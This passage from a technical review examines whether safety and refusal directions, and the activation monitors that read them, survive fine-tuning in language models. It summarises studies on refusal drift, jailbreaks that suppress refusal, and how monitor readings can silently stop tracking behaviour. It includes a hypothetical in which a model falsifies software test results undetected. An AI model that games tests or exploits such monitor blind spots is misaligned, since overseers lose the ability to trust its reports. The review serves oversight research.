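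Li and colleagues tested four published methods for finding safety regions. They applied each method to ten sets of harmful requests, then measured overlap as the number of components in all ten regions divided by the number in at least one. They could not reproduce the results of one method, which looks for safety-critical layers. The table shows results for two of the other three.

| Method | Components it selects | Overlap | Overlap without components that ordinary requests also use |
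|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Individual weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| SafeNeuron | Rows and columns of weights | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |

Li and colleagues conclude that current methods do not find a stable region. However, with ten datasets, their overlap measure can be low even when the regions are mostly the same. If 80% of each region were shared by all ten datasets and the other 20% were unique to one, the overlap would be only 0.8/(0.8 + 10 × 0.2), or about 0.29. Many of these figures are therefore compatible with a large stable core, though they don't prove that one exists.

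The sharp fall in the last column matters more, because it means that many of the components the ten regions share are also important for ordinary requests, which is a problem for the third requirement. When each dataset covered a single type of harm, SNIP's regions also overlapped more for datasets with similar content, which suggests that the method is partly identifying the topic of the requests. These results concern individual weights and neurons, but a concept direction in activation space can be stable even if it depends on many weights.

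### Narrower concepts

Safety may be too broad to count as one concept. A model has to understand a request, recognise that it is harmful, decide to refuse and word the refusal. The first step uses general language skills, so some entanglement is unavoidable. *Minionese* (2026) reports that Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated two of the later steps. They found one direction for harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and another for refusal just after it. Some jailbreaks suppressed refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. A monitor for harmful requests should therefore use the harmfulness direction, since the refusal direction could miss the cases where the model is about to comply.

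Teo, Abdullaev and Nguyen (2025), in *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, provide some evidence that a model's representations of broader concepts can also be changed separately. They made two modified versions of Llama 2 7B Chat that no longer separated safe from unsafe prompts linearly. One version's representations of truthfulness and emotion were also distorted, but the other's remained intact. They judged this from plots of the two strongest directions for each concept, so they could have missed smaller changes.

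Gender in BERT is a simpler case. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's vector representations of short biographies, then trained a classifier to predict each person's profession. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, while a measure of gender bias in the predictions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. A linear subspace carried gender and affected the predictions, but most of the information about professions lay outside it.

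None of these experiments directly tests whether unrelated training would use a narrow concept's directions. The closest evidence comes from Ponkshe and colleagues, who found that updates spread their squared size evenly across directions. In a layer with 2,048 outputs, a typical direction would receive about 0.05% of a maths update's squared size. But the top alignment directions had an outsized effect without receiving a larger share, so a small change along a concept direction might still matter. A direct test would fine-tune a model on an unrelated task with and without updates along the concept's directions, then compare how well it learned the task and whether the directions still predicted and controlled the concept.

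## Whether a protected direction keeps its meaning

Suppose a developer has found a direction that represents a concept, controls the behaviour that depends on it, and is little involved in other learning. Keeping later updates away from that direction may not preserve its meaning, because the meaning depends on the layers before and after it, which training can still change.

### A concept and its context

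A simple example is a layer that passes two numbers through unchanged, so its weights have rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first number measures deception, and a monitor reads it after the layer. The second measures how fictional the text is. To protect the deception concept, the developer requires every update to have no effect on inputs along the direction (1, 0), as gradient projection memory would. Training on a new task then adds an update with rows (0, 0.5) and (0, 0), which meets this requirement.

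| Input | Deception reading before | Deception reading after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0): deception | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1): deception in fiction | 1 | 1.5 |
| (0, 2): very fictional, no deception | 0 | 1 |

The layer responds to the pure concept exactly as before, but the reading now mixes deception with fiction. A very fictional text with no deception gets the same score as a plain case of deception.

An output-side constraint keeps the top row of every update at zero, so it rules this update out. The reading remains the same function of the layer's input, even for inputs that nobody sampled.

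The same constraint also stops the layer from learning better evidence for the concept. Suppose the second number measured how far an answer contradicts the model's own notes. Contradictions are evidence of deception, so adding half of that number to the reading could improve the monitor. The update would have the same rows as before, so the constraint would still block it. Whether the update does harm depends on what the second number measures, which the constraint does not take into account.

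### Partial protection in a deep network

The layer-by-layer guarantee of gradient projection memory requires protecting whole activations, but a concept direction is only one component of an activation. An old activation can be written as x = cv + r, where v is the concept direction, c is the strength of the concept and r is everything else. An update ΔW with ΔWv = 0 still changes the layer's response to x by ΔWr. The next layer therefore receives a different input, even for old examples, and its own update can add further changes.

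Applying the output-side constraint to every layer doesn't solve this. Suppose the layer above is followed by a second one with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and the monitor reads the first number after both. For the input (1, 0), the reading is 1. An update to the first layer with rows (0, 0) and (1, 0) adds nothing along the concept direction, but it changes that layer's output to (1, 1) and the monitor's reading to 2. This happens because the unchanged second layer was already computing the concept partly from a direction that the constraint didn't cover. Protecting that direction too, and everything that feeds into it, could soon rule out changes to much of the network.

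Language models usually rescale activations to a standard size before a layer uses them, so a change in another direction can also change the concept component that the layer receives. If training changes an activation from (3, 4) to (3, 7), the concept component, which is the first number, is still 3. After rescaling to length one, it falls from 0.6 to 0.39.

If later layers stop responding to the concept direction, the model's behaviour changes while the monitor's readings stay the same. The readings are still accurate, but what they measure no longer affects the behaviour. An input-side constraint on those layers would preserve their response to the direction itself, but they could still learn to cancel that response whenever some other direction is active.

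### Fixed vectors, fixed readings and new cases

The monitor's vector is the easiest thing to keep fixed because it is a stored list of numbers, but the activations it is applied to can still change. Keeping the readings fixed on old examples is harder, but projection can do it if the protected subspace at every layer contains all of those examples' activations. Developers usually want the readings to be correct on new cases, which neither a fixed vector nor fixed old readings can ensure.

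The representation may have to change for the monitor to be correct on new cases. Suppose a chat model learns to run software tests and begins to falsify the results. The layer's inputs in these cases lie along a third direction, which no old example used, so the deception reading is zero. For the monitor to detect these cases, the layer must learn to map inputs along the third direction to outputs along the concept direction. A constraint that covers only the old examples allows this, but it also allows an update that pushes the reading below zero. An output-side constraint prevents both changes, so the monitor keeps missing this kind of deception.

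Sometimes the old readings are wrong as well. Correcting Llama 3 8B's over-refusal, for instance, would mean changing its response to old examples.

A concept can also survive while its direction changes. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) follows features through training with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder fitted to many saved versions of a model at once. Each feature has one activation value per token, shared by all the versions, but a separate direction in each version. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) used crosscoders to study Pythia 1B, a small open language model, after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of training. Features for low-level patterns, such as a particular word fragment, faded, while features that detect grammar emerged and grew stronger. Freezing the early features would have preserved directions that the model later used less.

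### How far representations move

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on several tasks and compared its activations on test examples before and after. Chopra also passed both sets of activations through a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model and compared the features. The table gives the cosine similarities at layer 22, near the end of the network, after training on 2,000 examples.

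| Training task | Activations | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Grade-school maths | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.707 |

At a cosine of 0.96, the perpendicular component is 28% of the activation's length, which is enough to alter many features. The drop in the second column doesn't prove that the features changed their meaning, because a feature switches on only above a threshold and a small shift can turn it on or off. A dictionary fitted to the original model may also describe the new activations poorly.

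A network's representations move more when it learns a sequence of tasks without protection. Trivedi and Melwani (2026), in *The Stable Recovery Manifold*, trained an image network on ten tasks from CIFAR-100. By the end, the main directions of its final activations for the first task had turned by an average of 65 degrees. Accuracy on that task fell from 77% to 9% with the original classifier. When they fitted a new classifier to the activations at each stage, accuracy averaged about 70% over the sequence. They conclude that the old knowledge survived and moved as a whole to new directions. However, features learned from the other nine tasks would probably support a fairly good classifier for the first task too. A similarity measure that ignores rotation also fell to 0.49 in the last group of layers, so the representation did more than rotate.

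Monitors on language models have a milder version of this problem. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026), fixed probes lost accuracy when the model was fine-tuned, but new probes trained on the updated activations recovered most of the loss. Privacy training did the most damage to probes for private information, while safety training left a refusal probe comparatively stable. So the concept most at risk may be the one the new training targets.

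A fixed probe can keep working after further training. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested harmfulness probes from four base models on models trained from them, and reported that the probes carried over to versions trained on a stronger model's reasoning. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found that ordinary probes became unreliable after refusal training, but that describing each activation by its similarity to a set of anchor examples, instead of by its raw coordinates, substantially reduced the problem. The improvement makes sense if the activations partly rotate together, because a common rotation doesn't change the angles between them.

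A probe that still works is weak evidence that the direction still controls behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied truthfulness and sentiment. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the direction that best detected the concept differed from the one that best changed the model's behaviour when added to its activations. When they mapped directions from one model to another, the probes kept 81–91% of their above-chance performance, but in 11 of 12 pairs of models, the directions for changing behaviour kept a smaller share of their effect.

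Training directly on a probe's reading is harder still. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained models this way to avoid harmful answers, and found that the activations drifted away from the original probe. Refitting the probe to the new activations mattered most, so a goal defined on one permanently fixed direction would suit this kind of training poorly.

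### Anchoring the refusal direction

The best evidence on what happens when researchers try to keep a concept direction fixed comes from refusal. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three chat models on 6,659 reasoning problems and 10,000 general dialogues, and recomputed each model's refusal direction during training as a difference of means. The direction drifted in all three models, most sharply in the first pass over the data. The drift tended to be larger in deeper layers in the two Llama models, and was larger in the middle layers in Qwen2.

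Their method, ProCon, adds a penalty to the training loss:

α Σ |r · x − r · x₀|,

where r is the original refusal direction in a layer, x is the current activation and x₀ is the original model's activation for the same token. The sum runs over all layers and all tokens in the training answers. This is a soft constraint on readings rather than a projection of weight updates, and it applies to the new training examples rather than to old ones.

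A strong penalty throughout training protected safety best but made the models learn less. Du and colleagues therefore tried a strong penalty at the start, followed by training with no penalty. The table shows how often harmful requests and jailbreaks succeeded. An attempt counted as a success if the answer contained no standard refusal phrases.

| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
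| Before fine-tuning | 6.1% | 5.7% | 18.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2% | 71.3% | 69.1% |
| Light penalty throughout | 28.8% | 62.7% | 36.3% |
| Strong penalty at the start | 20.5% | 37.9% | 33.5% |
| Strong penalty at the start, plus 1,000 safety examples | 12.9% | 9.2% | 17.6% |

Accuracy on the reasoning task stayed within about a point of ordinary fine-tuning in every case. Much of the drop in successful attacks in the last row comes from the safety examples. On Llama 2, adding them without any penalty reduced successful attacks to 35.3%. Du and colleagues don't report that comparison for the other two models.

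The results also fit the point about partial protection, since attacks succeeded more often when the light penalty covered only the last layer than when it covered every layer. The success rates were 48.3% versus 28.8% on Llama 2, 69.7% versus 62.7% on Llama 3, and 46.1% versus 36.3% on Qwen2.

Du and colleagues found that the penalty reduced drift, and they conclude that drift is one cause of the loss of safety. This conclusion is plausible, but a penalty on any direction holds a model closer to its original state. Repeating the experiment with random directions would show how much of the effect depends on choosing the refusal direction.

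### When the direction and the behaviour separate

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado give a reason to doubt that drift is the main problem. In their experiments on replay and distillation, they recomputed the refusal direction after each of the three tasks, using the same prompts and layer each time. They removed each model's current direction from its activations and measured how many refusals disappeared. The table shows the results after the third task.

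| | Cosine with original direction | Harmful requests answered | Refusals lost when the direction is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 1 | 52.1% | 42% |
| Mistral, tasks only | 0.737 | 69.6% | none (refusals rose) |
| Mistral, replay of safe answers | 0.718 | 1.0% | 19% |
| Mistral, distillation | 0.976 | 46.7% | 32% |
| Llama, original | 1 | 5.8% | 69% |
| Llama, tasks only | 0.891 | 38.3% | 65% |
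| Llama, replay of safe answers | 0.827 | 1.2% | 6% |
| Llama, distillation | 0.995 | 4.9% | 71% |

On Mistral, the direction turned by about the same angle with task training alone as with replay, but the model trained on the task alone answered 70% of harmful requests and the one trained with replay answered 1%. Distillation barely changed the direction, but it also preserved the original model's faults, so a high cosine similarity between the old and new directions is a good sign only if the original model behaved well.

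Some of the measured drift could be noise. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) recomputed refusal directions from resampled prompts and found that the cosines between them were mostly above 0.9, but between 0.7 and 0.8 in some layers of Qwen3 8B. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado avoid much of this noise by reusing the same prompts, and the 0.995 for distillation shows that their procedure can produce nearly the same direction twice.

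For Llama with replay, the recomputed direction still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, but removing it eliminated only 6% of refusals. A monitor on that direction could have kept detecting harmful prompts while refusal depended on something else. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado point out that a different direction, or the same kind of direction in another layer, might account for the remaining refusals.

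### A penalty on writing into the refusal subspace

Nobody seems to have published a test that protects one concept with an exact projection and then checks whether the concept still applies correctly to new kinds of cases. The closest method to the output-side constraint is a penalty in *RefusalGuard*. Asif and Amiri (2026) freeze the model and train small modules that edit its hidden activations. The penalty is the squared size of each edit's component inside the refusal subspace, which they compute from the original model as a cone. Edits in other directions are not penalized.

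After training on ten harmful examples, Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse 70.5% of the harmful requests in AdvBench if the training used LoRA, and 0.9% if it used RefusalGuard. The figures for Gemma 2 9B were 69.0% and 1.3%.

The harmfulness scores for the same answers are less reassuring. About 21% of the Llama answers under RefusalGuard seem to have received the highest harmfulness score, compared with 67% under LoRA. Either the grader misjudged many refusals, or the model often produced refusal wording together with harmful content. In the second case, the penalty would have preserved refusal wording better than it kept harmful content out of the answers.

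RefusalGuard also left Llama with lower accuracy on grade-school maths than LoRA did, 67.0% against 76.0%. Asif and Amiri describe this as a trade-off between safety and usefulness, but the edits outside the refusal subspace probably damaged existing skills. The ten training examples contained no maths, so a lack of room to learn it can't explain the difference.

*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) constrains features instead of a single subspace. It penalises adding or removing features but lets training change how strongly the existing ones respond. The fine-tuned image model kept more of its original features than with a plain L2 penalty, and gave more weight to those that helped with the new task. This gives a concept some room to adapt, but a feature that stays active on the same images may still not apply correctly to new ones.

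### Blocking a direction during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, a 2025 method, uses a located direction for the opposite purpose. It removes the direction from the activations during training to keep the model from learning to rely on an unwanted concept.

Removing a direction v from the activations is closely related to gradient projection. If P removes the component along v, the next layer receives Px instead of x, and its weight gradient, δ(Px)ᵀ, has no component along v on the input side. The error signal passed back through P also has no component along v, so a layer that feeds directly into this point gets no gradient for writing along v. Under plain gradient descent, removing the direction therefore imposes both the input-side and the output-side constraint at that point.

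Projection leaves the concept in the activations during training, so new skills can draw on it. Ablation removes the concept's direction from the activations, but this doesn't necessarily block the concept. If fiction often accompanies deception in the training data, removing the deception component turns (deception, fiction) activations of (1, 1) into (0, 1), and training can use the fiction component as a substitute.

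The closest measurements come from a related experiment in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* by Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026). They edited the weights of five chat models so that the layers could write into the refusal direction only weakly or not at all. They then fine-tuned every weight on ordinary instruction data, roughly 0.1% of which was refusals. Unlike concept ablation, this edit removes the direction before training and doesn't stop training from restoring it.

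The edit reduced the average refusal rate on harmful prompts from 90% to 6%, and fine-tuning brought it back to 61%. The same fine-tuning barely changed the refusal rate of unedited models. Yet fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79% of the edit in any run. It changed the weights that write into the refusal direction about three times as much as those that write into a random direction, but the changes were almost perpendicular to the original pattern of weights.

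The type of training affected how much of the behaviour returned. Reinforcement learning on a different dataset left the refusal rate at 7%. A separate edit that made answers shorter kept 73% of its effect after the instruction training, probably because few examples in that data counteracted it.

Glass and colleagues conclude that the models recovered refusal by a different route. The weights that write into the old direction regained only about 1% of their lost strength, which supports this conclusion. But the researchers did not remove the old direction again after fine-tuning, so the returned refusals may still depend partly on it.
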